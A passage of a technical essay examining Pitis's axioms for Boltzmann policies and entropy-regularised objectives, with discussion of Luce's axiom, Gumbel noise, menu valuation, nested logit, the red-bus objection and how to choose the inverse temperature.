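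The proof relies heavily on Value IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. The argument for it is that under Policy IIA, removing an option with probability p always multiplies the other probabilities by 1/(1 − p). Two removals with the same p therefore have the same effect on choice, and Value IIA requires them to have the same effect on value. For instance, removing one of five equally good options must lower value by exactly as much as removing the worse of two options when the agent takes it 20 per cent of the time. At β = 1, both removals lower value by 0.22, whereas an agent that always takes the best option loses nothing in either case.

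Pitis shows that, given the other assumptions, the value axioms can be replaced with marginal consistency, which requires that when an option improves slightly, the menu's value rises by the improvement times the option's probability. This condition has some appeal, because average utility behaves strangely under a Boltzmann policy. Raising C's utility by 0.01 lowers the agent's average utility by about 0.0005, because the agent now takes C more often and A less. Under Pitis's formula, the same change raises the menu's value by 0.0009. But the agent's average utility still falls, and someone who cared about utility would want to change the policy rather than the way of valuing menus.

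Pitis acknowledges that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable, and takes that value as a premise. Being able to change one's mind is useful when one might learn something, but expected utility already includes that gain, just as it includes the gain from exploration. The entropy bonus is the same even if the agent knows all the utilities and nothing will change.

### Luce's axiom and random noise

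Luce's original axiom is weaker than Policy IIA. It requires only that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. The agent then chooses options in proportion to positive weights. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats this as equivalent to the logit model, since any positive weight can be written as exp(βU). But that only defines U from the choices. If the utilities come from somewhere else and are all positive, choosing in proportion to utility also satisfies Luce's axiom. Pitis excludes this rule by requiring the odds to depend only on differences in utility. Under the proportional rule, utilities of 2 and 1 give odds of 2 to 1, but adding 10 to both changes the odds to 12 to 11, even though the zero point of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale is arbitrary.

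In an older theory of random choice, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option's value varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and that people take whichever option has the highest value at the time. If the noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, these choices satisfy Luce's axiom. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent, identical noise with this property when people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs. Other distributions also satisfy the axiom if people choose only from pairs.

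Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker requirement. If someone is offered coffee, tea or milk, and then k identical cups of each, the chance that she takes coffee should be the same both times. In Thurstone's theory, only Gumbel noise guarantees this.

Random utility could also explain the option premium. With zero-mean Gumbel noise, the expected value of the best option, noise included, is exactly (1/β) log Z, or 2.408 in the example. The person takes B only when B is the best option that day, and the noise on the option she takes averages 0.832, which is the entropy. If the noise represents real changes in what the options are worth to her, this 0.832 is a real gain that she gets by maximising. If it represents errors in her estimates, she gets only 1.575 on average, and the other 0.832 is overestimation. Pitis suggests that repeatedly maximising noisy estimates might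 produce roughly Gumbel errors and so lead to the soft Bellman equation, but says that an exact argument would have to justify the noise model.

### What is a menu worth?

Economists had already found that Luce's axiom doesn't determine the value of a menu. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, subtract κ log n from the value of a menu with n options, where κ measures dislike of large menus. Changing κ doesn't change the Boltzmann probabilities with which the agent chooses from a given menu. The table shows how much κ can change the values of the menus at β = 1.

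| Menu | Average utility | Value with κ = 0 | Value with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| A, B | 1.731 | 2.313 | 1.620 |
| A, B, C | 1.575 | 2.408 | 1.309 |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 1.445 | 2.494 | 1.108 |
| A, B, C and a copy of A | 1.745 | 2.918 | 1.531 |

Pitis's value has κ = 0. It rises with every option added to the menu, even a second copy of the worst option, which lowers average utility and gives the agent nothing new to choose. With κ = 1, the entropy bonus becomes a KL penalty for departing from a uniform reference distribution, and adding a copy of A to a menu that contains only A doesn't change its value. Pitis notes that valuing menus this way violates Value IIA, so the theorem doesn't support the most common version of the objective, which has a KL penalty. Pitis thinks that version would need a generalised IIA, in which the odds also depend on the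 reference probabilities.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki obtain the two values of κ from two similar axioms. Each relates the agent's preference between two menus today to how it would choose tomorrow if it faced all their options at once. The agent has κ = 0 if it prefers the menu whose options would have the higher total probability of being chosen, and κ = 1 if it prefers the one whose options would have the higher average probability. It isn't obvious that rationality requires either. An agent with κ = 0 also likes to make decisions early, because it benefits from the act of choosing and is impatient to receive that benefit. Fudenberg and Strzalecki remark that they would sometimes prefer one great option to a menu containing that option and several awful ones.

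### Other ways of spreading choices

*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies agents that maximise expected utility minus a sum of costs c(q(x)), one for each option, where c can be any suitable convex function. If choices also satisfy IIA, c must be a constant times q log q, apart from terms that don't affect choice, so IIA singles out Shannon entropy within this class. Pitis reaches the same result without assuming that the objective is a sum.

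With a cost of −log q, which the economist John Harsanyi used, the ratio between two options' probabilities depends on what other options are available. Suppose one option has a utility of 1 and the others have a utility of 0. With one other option, the agent is 1.62 times as likely to take the better option as the worse one. With ten others, it is only 1.10 times as likely to take the better option as each of the others. Under the Boltzmann policy with β = 1, the ratio is always 2.72. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that we might expect an agent with limited attention to discriminate less when the competition is stronger, as it does with the −log q cost.

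Tsallis entropy, (1 − Σ q(x)^α)/(α − 1), also breaks IIA except in the limit α → 1, where it becomes Shannon's entropy. With α = 2 and β = 1, the agent takes A three times as often as B. Adding an option with utility 1.5 raises that ratio to seven, and if we add a copy of A instead, the agent never takes B. Pitis tested the whole family by fixing two options at 1 and 0 and drawing the values of the others at random 500 times. The odds between the two fixed options stayed constant only under Shannon's entropy.

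Breaking IIA isn't always a fault. Pitis shows that Thompson sampling breaks it too. Suppose option *a* is worth 2 or 5 and option *b* is worth 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. An agent that draws a combination at random and takes the better option picks *a* three times as often as *b*. Now add an option *c*, known to be worth 3. The agent picks *c* when *a* is worth 2 and *b* is worth 0, so it now picks *a* only twice as often as *b*. This seems sensible, because *c* replaces *a* only when *a* and *b* are both worth less than *c*.

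IIA lets a designer add or remove actions without readjusting the relative probabilities of the rest. This is a good reason to want it in a system whose list of actions keeps changing, provided the actions are really distinct.

### Red buses and paraphrases

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the main objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. In the version that Blavatskyy (2023) describes, a traveller chooses between a car and a blue bus, and then a red bus becomes available, otherwise identical to the blue one. If the traveller was equally likely to take the car or the blue bus, the red bus should take half of the blue bus's share and leave the car's at 50 per cent. Under IIA, the car's share falls to 33 per cent.

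Pitis gives a similar example for language models. A model has eleven equally good answers, ten that paraphrase one another and one that is distinct. The Boltzmann policy gives the paraphrases about 91 per cent of the probability and the distinct answer about 9 per cent. If every answer has utility 0 and β is 1, a menu with one paraphrase and the distinct answer is worth 0.69, and adding the other nine paraphrases raises this to 2.40. It is hard to see this increase as the value of being able to choose.

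The same assumption can mislead someone who infers utilities from choices. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, describe a traveller who, when choosing between one bus and a train, takes the bus 60 per cent of the time, whatever its colour. When she can choose between the train and buses of three colours, she takes each bus 20 per cent of the time and the train 40 per cent. An observer who assumed IIA and saw only the second set of choices would conclude that she likes the train twice as much as any bus.

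*RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows a reversal like this in reward models. When each training question had four answers, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers above GPT-4's, even though a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. With two answers per question, it ranked them correctly. Pitis attributes the reversal to near-duplicates among the candidate answers.

The usual repair is nested logit, which Daniel McFadden introduced in 1978. The modeller sorts the options into groups, called nests. Within nest k, the agent follows a Boltzmann policy with its own inverse temperature βₖ. The value of the nest is

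Vₖ = (1/βₖ) log Σ exp(βₖU(x))

and the agent picks a nest with probability proportional to exp(μVₖ). If μ equals every βₖ, this is the ordinary Boltzmann policy. If μ is smaller, similar options compete mainly with one another. In the example with eleven answers, the ten paraphrases together get 76 per cent when μ is half of βₖ and 56 per cent when it is a tenth, and their share approaches one half as μ/βₖ approaches zero.

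Nested logit gives up IIA between nests, and with it the single formula that the theorem was meant to justify. It also requires deciding which options belong together and choosing values for μ and each βₖ. The groups may overlap. Gul and colleagues imagine three airlines, one flying to two destinations and the others each flying to a different one of them. The first airline shares a destination with each of the others, but those two share none. Under their solution, the attribute rule, a person first chooses a feature, here a destination, and then an option that has it. They stress that the relevant features depend on the person choosing and have to be inferred from behaviour.

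These alternatives have axioms too. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) gives them for nested logit. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) starts by requiring that adding an unrelated decision to the analysis not change a prediction, which is easier to accept than IIA. For example, a forecast of someone's route to work shouldn't depend on whether we also model what she eats for lunch. The Boltzmann form satisfies this requirement, but so does a population of Boltzmann choosers with different tastes, whose combined choices generally violate IIA. So the derivation of a formula from axioms is a reason to use it only if those axioms suit the options in question.

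### Which β?

These axioms require β to be positive but don't determine its value. It appears in the proof as an unknown constant in an exponential function. We can't infer β from choices separately from the scale of the rewards either. Pitis concludes that developers training a language model need to tune only the reward scale or the weight of the KL penalty, not both.

Once the scale is fixed, β does matter, and a higher β never lowers the actual return, meaning the expected total reward without any entropy bonus. Pitis gives a short proof of this standard result. Let policy 1 be the best when entropy has a weight of 0.1, and policy 2 the best when it has a weight of 1. Each does at least as well as the other under its own weight, so

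0.1 × (H₂ − H₁) ≤ J₁ − J₂ ≤ 1 × (H₂ − H₁)

where J is the actual return and H is the total discounted entropy. Both inequalities can hold only if H₂ is at least as large as H₁, and then J₁ is at least as large as J₂. If the rewards are correct and the agent can compute its policy exactly, a designer who cares only about return has no reason to stop at any finite β.

A very low β can lower the return and, worse, leave the soft Bellman equation with no finite solution. Pitis considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of everything later, and a risky one, which gives a reward of −25 and doubles that weight. Always taking the safe action gives a return of 20. Taking the risky action once and then the safe one forever gives −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, so an agent that maximises return never takes the risky action. A Boltzmann agent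 sometimes does, and each time it doubles the weight of all later entropy bonuses as well as later rewards. At β = 1 the soft Bellman equation still has a solution of about 20.01, but below a β of about 0.382 it has no finite solution.

Pitis removes this threshold with a further axiom, horizon continuity, which requires the far future to stop mattering under every policy. This axiom excludes the example, because an agent that always took the risky action would give each step twice the weight of the one before. The problem also can't arise when every action has a discount factor below 1, since the soft Bellman equation then has exactly one solution for every positive β.
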